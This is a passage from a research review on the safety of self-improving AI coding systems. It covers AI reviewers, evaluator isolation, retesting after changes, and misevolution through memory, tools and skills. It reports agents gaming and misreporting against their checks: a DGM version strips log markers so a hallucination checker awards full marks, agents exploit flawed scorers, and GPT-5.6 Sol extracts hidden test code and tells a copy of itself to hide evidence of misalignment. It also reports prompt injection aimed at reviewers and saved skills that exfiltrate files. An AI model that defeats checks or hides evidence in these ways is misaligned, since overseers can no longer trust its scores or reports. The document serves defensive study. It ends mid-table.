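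Every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort, while Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, accepted 78% and 51%. Across all settings, the reviewers rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. A self-improving system's archive could contain many changes like the wrong ones, because its evaluator has already removed any changes that fail obvious tests.

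Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The study also covered only one public project, and the models may remember its official fixes from training. Shen and colleagues still conclude that none of the settings makes a strong gate, although their company's product relies on AI review.

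An imperfect automated reviewer can still be worth using. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 16.7% of AI-written Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. If a reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones, about 9% of the accepted changes would be wrong. The 270 reviews by Opus 5.5 cost $23.30, or about nine cents each. At that price, reviewing 80 new versions would cost about $7, though a whole scaffold might take longer to review than a small fix.

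AI reviewers seem much weaker when the material calls for judgment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares three AI reviewers with people who had reviewed instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers raised only 5–7% of the human concerns that they could verify, such as outdated facts and commands that don't work. The best of them raised 2.2% of the concerns that depended mostly on judgment.

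Scoring AI reviewers by how well they match human comments can underrate them, because people also raise trivial points and miss real problems that an AI reviewer may find. Yang and colleagues rejected this scoring method for that reason. But authors acted on 71% of the human concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, so many of those concerns were probably worth raising. Instruction files closely resemble the prompts that systems such as Hyperagents rewrite, so operators of these systems should not assume that a reviewer that is good at finding code bugs will also recognise a bad instruction.

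### Shared blind spots

The main argument for AI reviewers is that they can read everything. A human reviewer who recognises 80% of bad changes but has time to check only a tenth of all changes would stop about 8% of the bad ones. An AI reviewer that checks every change and rejects 55% of the bad ones, the rate Opus 5.5 achieved at high effort, would stop almost seven times as many. People also miss faults in code they do read. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, bugs that had got past its own engineers.

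The main objection to using an AI reviewer is that it may have the same weaknesses as the system that wrote the change. If a reviewer missed 45% of bad changes and its misses were independent, ten bad changes would all get through about 0.03% of the time. If the ten changes all contained the same kind of fault, and the reviewer always missed 45% of the kinds of fault and always caught the rest, all ten would get through 45% of the time. Reviewing every change therefore gives little protection against a fault that the reviewer can't recognise.

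Experiments show that models can recognise many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a formal checking tool to prove that pieces of AI-written code had security holes, then asked the model that had written each piece to review it. The models identified 70 of the 89 pieces as vulnerable, so a separate review was useful even without a second model. But they still missed about one in five when told to look for security problems, and a reviewer in a self-improving system would have to look for many kinds of fault at once.

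Adding more reviewers from the same model family may not help much. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave 55 programming tasks to 30 agents based on two Claude models with different prompts. On 23 tasks, a majority of the agents failed. If every agent had failed independently at the average rate of 35.6%, that would have happened on only about four. The experiment measured how agents solve problems, not how they review changes, and some tasks were harder than others. Even so, it shows that a majority vote can give little protection when the voters are similar.

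Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, recommends using independent reviewers with different models and prompts, and approving a change only when they all agree. It also recommends training reviewers to admit when they are unsure. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not test models from different developers and leave open whether such models would fail on sufficiently different tasks. Requiring agreement would also block more good changes, since any reviewer could reject one by mistake.

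*The End of Code Review* warns that a bad change could also contain a prompt injection aimed at its reviewer. Using several models as reviewers would make this attack harder, but the same hidden instruction might work on more than one of them. Even without an attack, people tend to use another copy of an AI system to judge its work. Anthropic's evidence that Claude's code works includes a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks, and a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes.

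Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody has shown that it is adequate. The evidence supports this, but it also supports using AI reviewers to check every modification, because most changes would otherwise get no review at all. People could then concentrate on prompts, permissions and the review system itself, where judgment matters most and a mistake could affect every later version. They would still need to read some of the changes that the AI reviewers approved to find out what those reviewers miss.

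Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who were given an AI reviewer's comments found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The comments drew their attention to places the AI had already examined. Having people record their own findings before they see the comments would avoid this, but it would not reduce their workload. If the backlog of unreviewed changes still grows, the operator has to slow the self-improvement loop or accept changes that no person has read.

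An operator can measure how well this arrangement works by planting known bad changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and tests whether the company's oversight detects the sabotage. The measured catch rate would replace the assumed 80% in the sampling formula. It would apply only to the kinds of fault the testers thought to plant, so they would need to keep adding examples from real failures.

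## Keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach

Human and AI reviewers read only some of a self-improving system's changes, and they miss faults even in those. The evaluator is also a safeguard, because it scores every version and its scores determine which versions are likely to have descendants. If the scoring has a flaw, a version can exploit it without leaving the sandbox, exceeding its time limit or contacting the network, and later versions inherit the change that exploits it. This is objective hacking, which researchers who train models with rewards call reward hacking.

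Under the parent-selection rule in Hyperagents, one false score can steer the search. Suppose the three best versions each score 0.50 and have no children, so each has a weight of 0.50. A new version then exploits a flaw in the evaluator and scores 0.90. The average of the three best scores rises to 0.63, which gives the new version a weight of 0.94 and lowers the weight of each of the original three to 0.21. The new version is now about 4.5 times as likely as each of the original three to become the next parent.

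Even rare exploits matter, because a search keeps the highest-scoring versions. If each new version independently has a 1% chance of exploiting the scoring, and an exploit always gets the top score, an experiment with 80 versions has a 55% chance of ending with an exploit in first place. With a 5% chance per version, this rises to 98%.

### The hallucination experiment

The best-documented case in a self-improving system comes from a side experiment with the DGM. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

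The researchers ran the DGM for 150 iterations to try to fix this. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because the researchers expected an agent that hallucinated on one task to do so on others. The agent's program added special markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model had imitated a tool call.

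An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding hallucination. If it didn't hallucinate at all, it could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

Version 96's score of 1.67 reflected a real but partial improvement. Its lineage first got better at recording tool use, which made false claims easier to detect. It then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when the program detected that the tool had not run.

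Version 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and recorded tool use in a different format. The checking function found no markers in the model's text and gave it full marks. The model could still invent tool calls without the function detecting them.

A reviewer could easily have approved this edit. A comment in the new code describes it as using a structured format instead of text markers, which sounds like routine cleanup. The code doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the checker, but the effect on the score would have been the same either way.

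Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them. Although the agents could not change the hidden functions, their own editable code produced the markers that those functions relied on. A program outside the sandbox could have recorded the tool calls instead.

The archive linked version 114 to its parent and to the exact lines that had changed, which show the markers being removed. With only two modifications to read, a person could find the cause quickly. An automatic process that picked the highest score would have chosen version 114 over version 96.

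As a possible remedy, the DGM paper suggests including a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

### The Infinity Machine's kernel and gate

Ganesan built the Infinity Machine around a similar division. The fixed part, which he calls the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, archive, budgets and rules for accepting changes. Anything that would let the system change its own grade belongs there. The editable part, called the genome, holds the prompts, tools, reusable skills, playbook and the meta agent's procedure.

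The kernel also protects the evidence by recording tool calls itself, ignoring agents' own accounts of what they ran, and scoring each solution in a separate sandbox. An agent that stopped writing its own log markers, as version 114 did, would gain nothing in this system.

Agents see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, such as extra test cases or later observations, the kernel also calculates a private score and reports it as the result. For problems whose answers can be checked exactly, the private score comes from running the same check again, so it can expose a misreported result but not a flaw in the check.

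A change to the genome has to pass a gate. The meta agent proposes one edit and states the evidence for it, the problem's cause and the improvements it predicts. The kernel first confirms that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte. It then compares the new version with the current one on two sets of tasks, one that the system may learn from (held-in) and one set aside (held-out). The edit must satisfy

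$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge -0.03, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge -0.03, \qquad \frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}}} \le 1.5$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in score on each set and $c$ is the cost. The margin of 0.03 allows for noise. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel parks the edit until a person has looked at it.

Setting aside edits with large gains makes sense, because a sudden jump may well come from a flaw in the scoring. But an edit that gamed the tasks for a gain of 0.1 would not trigger the rule. The test sets are also small, with three held-in tasks and two held-out tasks, each run once.

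The gate has had little testing so far. The system has derived only one change for itself, the playbook that failed the cost check. The playbook scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks against 0.927 for the current version, a difference within the noise margin, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. Because the current version's held-out score is already perfect, those tasks can reveal a loss but not a gain. The gate correctly rejected the playbook for its cost, but it has not yet been tested on a change that games the scoring.

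### Four cases of gaming

Agents in the Infinity Machine did game the scores in its other loop, which searches for solutions to research problems. Ganesan reports four cases, most of which took a single iteration:

- One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers. An agent cut a network from five parameters to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count.
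- Another task asked for a larger quantum error-correcting code than the best known one. The scoring formula gave partial credit for near misses, and a failed attempt at a larger code scored 0.8127, above the 0.80 for a valid code of the known size.
- In a search for planets, agents reported dips in starlight 500–1,200% deep. A star cannot lose more than 100% of its light, so these were glitches in the data. The agents also submitted about 90 pairs of eclipsing stars that were easy to find.
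- After Ganesan had tightened the planet scoring, an agent noticed that the new rules did not cap the credit for events seen only once or twice. It submitted 240 single events and 39 supposed planets with two events each.

These cases show how quickly a capable agent finds a weakness in a scorer that its designer thought was adequate. None of them was a self-modification, so they do not show a gamed change spreading through a lineage. Of the 104 recorded runs in this part of the work, 39 beat their parent's public score, and eight of those gains depended wholly or partly on scoring that Ganesan later corrected.

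He credits private scores and tougher testing of the scorers with keeping the results reliable. The planet search supports tougher testing more than private scores. When he re-scored the first gamed catalogue under stricter rules, its public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and its hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. The hidden score had been inflated about as much as the public one because both used the same flawed rules. Hidden data prevents an agent from fitting its answer to the known cases, but a flawed rule still rewards the same bad answers on hidden data.

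To test the scorer, Ganesan gave it known planet candidates and invented ones. The final version accepted 47 of 60 candidates from one list, 30 of 49 from another, and none of 80 random fakes. Being this strict meant rejecting more than a fifth of the candidates on the first list. With only 80 fakes tested, the true acceptance rate for random fakes could still be nearly 4%, and an agent trying to score well will produce better fakes than a random generator.

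In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. The agent that shrank the adding network warned that a reviewer might regard the constants as hidden weights. Agents elsewhere reported mistakes in the testing tools instead of exploiting them. Ganesan concludes that reading agents' notebooks is a low-effort way to detect gaming.

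*HACKTRACE* (2026), which studies reward hacking in models that write code, offers some support for searching a system's notes for signs of cheating. In one set of 89 solutions judged to be cheating, 93% named the shortcut in a code comment. That figure may be inflated, because such comments also make cheating easier for a judge to recognise. Operators should search the notes, but finding no sign of cheating there is weak evidence that the score is honest.

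Ganesan is the sole author of this unreviewed report, and he also built the system, wrote most of the scorers and found the exploits. He saw no attempts to read hidden scores or escape a sandbox, but he acknowledges that he did not systematically audit the agents' records for them. The four cases are those he noticed, so there may have been others.

### A score that pointed the wrong way

The Infinity Machine normally requires a person to approve any evaluator an agent writes. In its autonomous mode, machine checks replace that approval. One agent chooses a problem and writes a verifier, a program that checks and measures solutions. The kernel runs the verifier on at least four examples with known outcomes. A second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier would accept, and the kernel tests each of them. After the search, another agent checks the best solution with its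 own program, without seeing the verifier.

These checks prevented one false discovery. In the first of three autonomous runs, the agent that set the task cited 215 as the record size for a certain error-correcting code. The auditing agent found that a public leaderboard already listed one of size 223. Without that audit, the system could have rediscovered a public code and announced it as a new record. In each run's final audit, the auditors also built between 20 and 24 invalid solutions, and the verifiers rejected all of them.

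In the second run, every check missed a basic mistake in the scoring. The task was to find a sorting network with fewer than the record 180 comparisons, where a sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 31 items in order. The agent that wrote the task reversed the two ends of the scoring range, so larger and therefore worse networks received higher scores.

| Comparisons in the network | Intended score | Actual score |
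|---|---|---|
| 186, a known larger network | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 180, the existing record | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179, a new record | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The kernel had checked that the verifier counted comparisons correctly, but it had not checked that a better count earned a better score. The auditor interpreted the range as its author had intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the score was 0.545 in the audit and 0.455 in the archive, but did not work out why they differed.

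No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no damage. If one had, the system would have treated the network as a step backwards and not reported it. In a loop that modifies itself, a reversed score would favour worse versions at every iteration, and the rising scores would make the experiment look successful.

Checking that the better of two valid examples scores higher would have caught the error, and Ganesan recommends adding this simple test. He had made the same mistake himself on a chip-design task and caught it before any agent ran. People evidently make this error too, so a human approval step might not have stopped it.

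### What a fixed evaluator costs

Keeping the evaluator out of reach also limits what a self-improving system can improve. Zhang and colleagues fixed the outer loop of Hyperagents partly for safety, and they acknowledge that this prevents full self-modification.

A fixed evaluator also keeps its flaws for the whole experiment. In the paper-review task, Hyperagents scores well by agreeing with past human decisions. It could agree because it has learned reviewers' biases, or because its foundation model has memorized which papers a conference accepted. Neither would make it a better judge of papers. Zhang and colleagues recommend varied measures that people update periodically, along with held-out tests and human oversight.

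People can change the evaluator without giving the system control of its own grade. They would have to re-score earlier versions, because old and new scores would not be comparable. The Infinity Machine makes part of this easy by storing the raw output of each check and recalculating the score when needed.

The side experiment in which Hyperagents could rewrite its parent-selection rule tested a limited step towards an editable outer loop. The evaluator stayed fixed, but the most recently added version chose the parents for the next iteration. The textbook method that the meta agents reproduced is called the upper confidence bound. It favours the version with the highest $U_i$:

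$$U_i = s_i + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $s_i$ is a version's score on a common scale, $n_i$ is the number of its children, $N$ is the total number of children and $w$ sets how much to favour versions with few children. Later rules added bonuses for diverse, recent or top-scoring versions, and some increased $w$ by 40% when scores stopped varying.

Parent selection affects safety even when every score is correct, because it decides which lineages continue. Suppose an archive has 100 children in total, and $w$ sets the weight of a bonus for versions with few children. Version A has a score of 0.9 and 20 children, and version B has a score of 0.6 and none. When $w$ is 0.1, A's total is 0.95 and B's is 0.81, so A becomes the parent. When $w$ is 0.2, B is chosen instead, with 1.03 to A's 0.99. Changing one number in an editable file can therefore redirect the search, and a version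 that adds a bonus for recent versions could favor its own descendants.

The changes that Zhang and colleagues describe look like genuine attempts to improve the search, and none involved tampering with scores. Editable selection did no better than the hand-written rule, so the experiment gives little reason to let the system control selection. The experiment was also a weak test of the danger, because the system had no evident reason to favour one lineage unfairly.

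### Objective hacking in stronger models

The DGM ran on a model from 2024, and more capable models are better at finding flaws in a test. A recent example comes from METR (2026), which tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

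METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the model's result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

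| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting those attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

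If a self-improving system's evaluator accepts every solution that passes the tests, it also counts cheating as success. The scores in the system's archive could then rise steeply, mostly because the system has become better at cheating. The DGM would be particularly vulnerable to this with a stronger model, because it shows the model a task's private tests when asking for the next modification. It relies on an instruction telling the model not to write fixes for that task alone.

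METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so operators cannot use its result as a cheating rate for other systems. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Operators can look for cheating in the record of each run as well as in the final score. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, a language model read the full records of 1,300 runs and gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scores near 0, and a first suspicious step, such as probing the verifier or opening a solution file, scores about 0.3. A score of 0.85 or more means that the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass of the verifier. In a self-improving system, an increase in runs with mid-range scores could warn the operator before any version had found a working exploit.

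A model that thinks about its test may not do what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reasoned about the test more often. Those versions rarely both recognised a test of their preferences and answered against the grader's stated wishes. GPT-5.5 did so markedly more often, but only with one arrangement of the prompt. An operator who searches the reasoning for mentions of a grader would therefore find some models that are aware of the grader but don't follow it.

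METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Selection in a self-improving system could have the same effect. If an operator discards every version that the cheating detector catches, the remaining versions either don't cheat or cheat undetected. Suppose that 5% of new versions cheat and the detector catches 90% of them. About 0.5% of new versions would then cheat undetected, and the chance of at least one among 80 new versions would be about 33%. To find these versions, the operator could run a second detector, not used for selection, on the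 highest-scoring versions.

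## Rechecking safety as changes accumulate

A version can have a legitimate score, pass every safety check and still become unsafe later. A check covers only the conditions present when it ran, and a modification may depend on one of those conditions without anyone noticing. If that condition changes, the same code can start to cause harm.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that need permission for their actions. The lead author, Yunbei Zhang, is not the Jenny Zhang who led the DGM and Hyperagents papers.

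### A stored permission that went out of date

In the study's main example, an agent's original program requests permission from an authorisation service before every protected action. Each request takes 12 units and each action takes 1, so ten permitted actions take 130. A modification then makes the program store the first answer. Before each later action, it checks only whether the version number of its access token (a digital pass) has changed, which takes 1 unit. Ten actions now use about 32 units, 75% fewer than before. This is safe as long as every change in permission also changes the token's version number.

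The service later introduces delegated permission, in which the agent's permission depends on a grant someone else holds. If that grant is revoked, the agent loses its permission, but its own token keeps the same version number. The original program, which had looked wasteful, stops at once. The modified program finds the version number unchanged and keeps acting, so if the revocation comes after the fifth of ten actions, it carries out five unauthorised ones.

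Yunbei Zhang and colleagues had three foundation models modify programs of this kind: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder, an open-weight coding model. The study covered 72 histories, each a sequence of modifications that began with a correct program. Only programs that passed the full set of tests could be selected. After four iterations, the researchers introduced either delegated permission or a rule allowing a resource to be reclassified above a token's clearance. The test environment kept its own record of every protected action, so a program could not hide one. Programs also had to complete the permitted work, so a program that refused everything failed.

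Under the new rules, 22 of the 24 current programs from GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. None of Sonnet's 24 programs were unsafe, but most failed to do some permitted work. Qwen's programs and all 72 original programs remained correct.

GPT-5.6 Sol's modifications were reliable under the conditions that the tests covered. In a separate experiment whose rules stayed the same, all 792 of the program states selected from its work were correct. The 22 failures involved a new rule outside those conditions. Which model failed also depended on the task. On Casbin, an open-source permission engine, the lasting failures came from Sonnet.

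### Old scores kept unsafe programs running

Most of the unsafe programs were easy to repair. When the models kept editing the current program and the system tested it against the new rules, no history ended with an unsafe program. But a system with an archive may choose among its versions by the scores they earned earlier. When the researchers selected programs by stored scores in the same 72 histories, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use for all six remaining iterations. This produced 132 unsafe selections, and in 123 of them a new proposal that passed the current tests was available.

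A self-improving system must choose which version to run and which to edit next. Testing only the version it edits did not help, because the unsafe program kept running.

| What the system retested under the new rules | Unsafe programs at the end, original tests (of 72) | Unsafe programs at the end, independent tests (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither choice | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version to edit | 22 | 23 |
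| Only the version to run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Retesting the version to run increased the average number of tests per history from 439 to about 541, or 23%.

A second experiment used the DGM's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring, along with OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet produced 48 histories, and the new rule took effect after eight iterations. Selection by old scores kept the same unsafe programs through iteration 100 in 22 of the 48 histories, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative.

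In one DGM case, a program from iteration 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new tests. The archive also held correct programs from iterations 9 and 13. When the system selected by old scores, it chose the iteration 3 program every time. When the researchers refreshed the scores, it switched to the iteration 13 program before the model had written any new code.

They refreshed the scores at iteration 20 and let the search continue to iteration 60. None of the 48 final programs was unsafe on the original tests, compared with 22 under the old scores. On independent tests, which combined permissions and requests in ways the models had never seen, 3 of 48 were unsafe, compared with 25. The refresh also restored useful work, with 43 programs fully correct on the independent tests, compared with 6 under the old scores.

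The three remaining failures show that new scores are only as reliable as the tests used to produce them. One program stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. After permissions changed, rechecking request A updated the shared number, so the old decision for request B looked current. The original tests never included requests in that order.

A faulty version can also replace one that passed. In one longer history, the researchers chose programs by current tests throughout. The chosen program was correct at iteration 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, according to the independent tests. A new modification caused each failure, so retesting the archive once would not have been enough.

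### When every proposal fails

An unsafe program can also stay in use when the rules have not changed and the tests have already caught it. In each iteration of this study, the model offers two modified programs, and the system chooses among them and the current one. Let $A_g$ be the set of these candidates that pass the tests in iteration $g$. A common rule for the next program $w_g$ is

$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty} \end{cases}$$

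The second line is meant to protect a working program from bad proposals, but it also keeps the current program running when that program has failed too. In one follow-up experiment, the researchers counted 346 selections of an unsafe program after full testing had begun. In every case, the tests had rejected the current program and both proposals, and the system kept running the current one. All but one of these selections came from Qwen's histories.

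The system could instead return to the original program, return to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pause until a proposal passes. To compare the rules, Yunbei Zhang and colleagues started from 42 programs that had already failed and gave each rule the same proposals and test results. Every proposal failed in 6 of the 42 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 8 with Sonnet. In all 14 of these cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while returning to the original restored safety.

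The fallback was nearly certain to succeed, because the original program was known to be correct. How often the system needed it is more informative. Even with two strong models, no candidate passed in 14% to 19% of first attempts at repair.

A rollback can fail if the operator trusts an old test result. When the new permission rules took effect, the researchers looked up the latest program that had passed all the old tests in each of the 72 histories. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and 15 were wrong in other ways. A version therefore has to pass the current tests as well before the operator returns to it.

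Sometimes no stored version passes. In another experiment, the researchers added a requirement for receipts that broke every program in 24 archives, including the originals, so only pausing was safe. The first iteration produced a working repair in 23 histories, and the last history needed two iterations. Pausing therefore left the system idle for one iteration in one history, while under the keep rule, an unsafe program ran during that iteration. Researchers can easily accept such a pause in an experiment, but a service that people depend on would need a manual alternative.

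The version that the model edits also affects how quickly it finds a repair. After six repair iterations, the three models that had written the 42 failed programs left 14 unsafe when they edited the failed code, but only one when they went back and edited the original. The choice mattered much less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet, which left at most one unsafe program either way. The DGM's archive already allows an early version to become a parent again, but its selection rule doesn't favour early versions after a safety failure.

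Stronger models still need safeguards while they work on a repair. In the follow-up experiment, all 66 of Sonnet's histories ended with a correct program, but 39 were unsafe at some point, which a test of only the final version would have missed.

### What the protection cost, and where it applies

Safe selection preserved some of the benefit of self-modification. The researchers followed 288 matched sets of histories for 12 iterations, across tasks on user sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent. They measured how much cheaper the final programs were to run than the originals.

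| Rule | Fully correct at the end (of 288) | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, full tests from iteration 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original program, full tests from iteration 4 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to an earlier version that passes the current tests | 288 | 43.5% |

The largest saving is overstated because some programs became cheaper by leaving out checks they needed. In the consent tasks under the first rule, an unsafe program replaced a safe one 61 times, and the unsafe program was cheaper in 60 of those cases. An operator who selected programs by cost would have favoured most of these unsafe replacements.

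The savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch, testing would cost more than the savings. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 37% lower than the original program's under full testing, and 35% lower under rollback. Frequent retesting is therefore easiest to afford for programs that run many times between changes.

The testbed is small and its conditions are unusually favourable. The programs are short, the original is correct, the rules are exact, and the researchers assume the tests give correct results. The foundation model that edits the programs stays fixed, so the system does not rewrite its own method of improvement. The operator of a larger self-improving system may lack both a correct first version to return to and a complete statement of what the system is allowed to do.

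The results also do not show how common such failures are elsewhere, though they are good evidence of how an unsafe version can survive. When Yunbei Zhang and colleagues evolved customer-service agents for airline and retail tasks, unauthorised actions did not become more frequent. After a simulated customer withdrew consent, the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 63 of 672 tests before evolution and 57 of 672 afterwards.

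### Drift through memory, tools and skills

Accumulated changes can become unsafe when outside rules change, but also when an agent carries forward a bad lesson from its own work. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of two coding agents that discover the same way around a permission check. One keeps no record of it, so the failure ends with the task. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again in later work.

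Their review describes six forms such a risk can take: shifting goals, accumulating errors, contaminated experience, weakening safety constraints, distorted selection, and inheritance by later systems. It does not measure how often they occur. It warns that several descendants with the same fault may have acquired it separately, for example from a shared foundation model. To show that the fault was inherited, researchers have to trace it through the stored material and test the descendants independently.

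Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made some of the earliest systematic measurements of self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, which they call misevolution. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, they tested agents before and after changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, a search program improved an agent's steps for solving coding problems over 20 iterations. Neither process trained the agent on harmful requests. The researchers then gave both agents requests for harmful code and also tried adding a short safety instruction.

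| Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow made three independent attempts and combined them into an answer. The combining step tended to give more weight to the most detailed attempt, which could also be the most dangerous if the request was harmful. A reviewer reading the workflow would probably have approved it because it looked harmless, so this kind of fault is easier to find by testing behaviour than by reading code.

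The memory result is harder to interpret because the agent's prompt held no stored strategies before the experiment. Some of the drop may come from adding a block of coding advice, whatever the advice contained. The effect is the same for an operator, but it might appear as soon as the agent has any memory instead of growing with each iteration.

Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Checks every 50 rounds would not have found the problem until round 100.

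A tool written for one task can carry a fault into another. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, while the second required more care about security. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In some cases the tool was insecure, and in others it was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. The experiment shows that reusing tools can be dangerous, but not that each new tool is worse than the last.

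The researchers also saw safety decline in models that trained on self-generated data. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

In the more recent *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as skills, and traced a single fault from the task that produced it to a later task where it did harm. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that automatically sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends out the files.

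Their benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks. In each episode, three blocks of harmful tasks alternate with three blocks of related, harmless tasks, and the agent updates its skills after each block. The researchers then clear everything except the skill library and give the agent three ordinary tasks. They tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills:

- All 21 wrote at least one unsafe skill.
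- In 19, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill during the final tasks.
- In 15, it did harm on those tasks, or 14 according to a second AI judge.

How much harm the agents did depended heavily on the method they used to write skills. With one method, every agent did harm on 25% to 31% of the final tasks. With another, the agents wrote unsafe skills but never did harm on those tasks. Improvement in ordinary work did not show that an agent was safe. Writing skills led the agents to complete more of the harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more of the harmful tasks in 17.

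In two combinations the researchers studied more closely, the first three harmful tasks raised the rate of harm in the final session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it to only 41.3%. Mixing harmless tasks into the updates did not remove the unsafe steps.

Mao and colleagues deliberately supplied the harmful tasks, and all the agents used one foundation model, so the results do not show how often agents pick up such skills in normal work. When they replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the final session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In the memory experiment, Shao and colleagues found a large drop in safety after ordinary coding work, but they measured responses to harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues measured harm during harmless ones. The two results are compatible because an agent could become more willing to obey a harmful request without doing damage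 in its ordinary work.

A self-improving system that works only on fixed benchmarks would not normally receive openly harmful requests. It could still save an unsafe shortcut that raised its score on a task, and the skill experiment shows how the shortcut could persist after that task ended.

To reduce the risk, the researchers built SafeEvolve, which checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent reuses it. One model marks unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow them but not add text. Later, the system favors skills with high usefulness and low risk, and it retires those that agents were using when harm occurred. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP also tests whether a repaired skill still works. The table gives results for one agent and two skill-writing methods on 150 final tasks.

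| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
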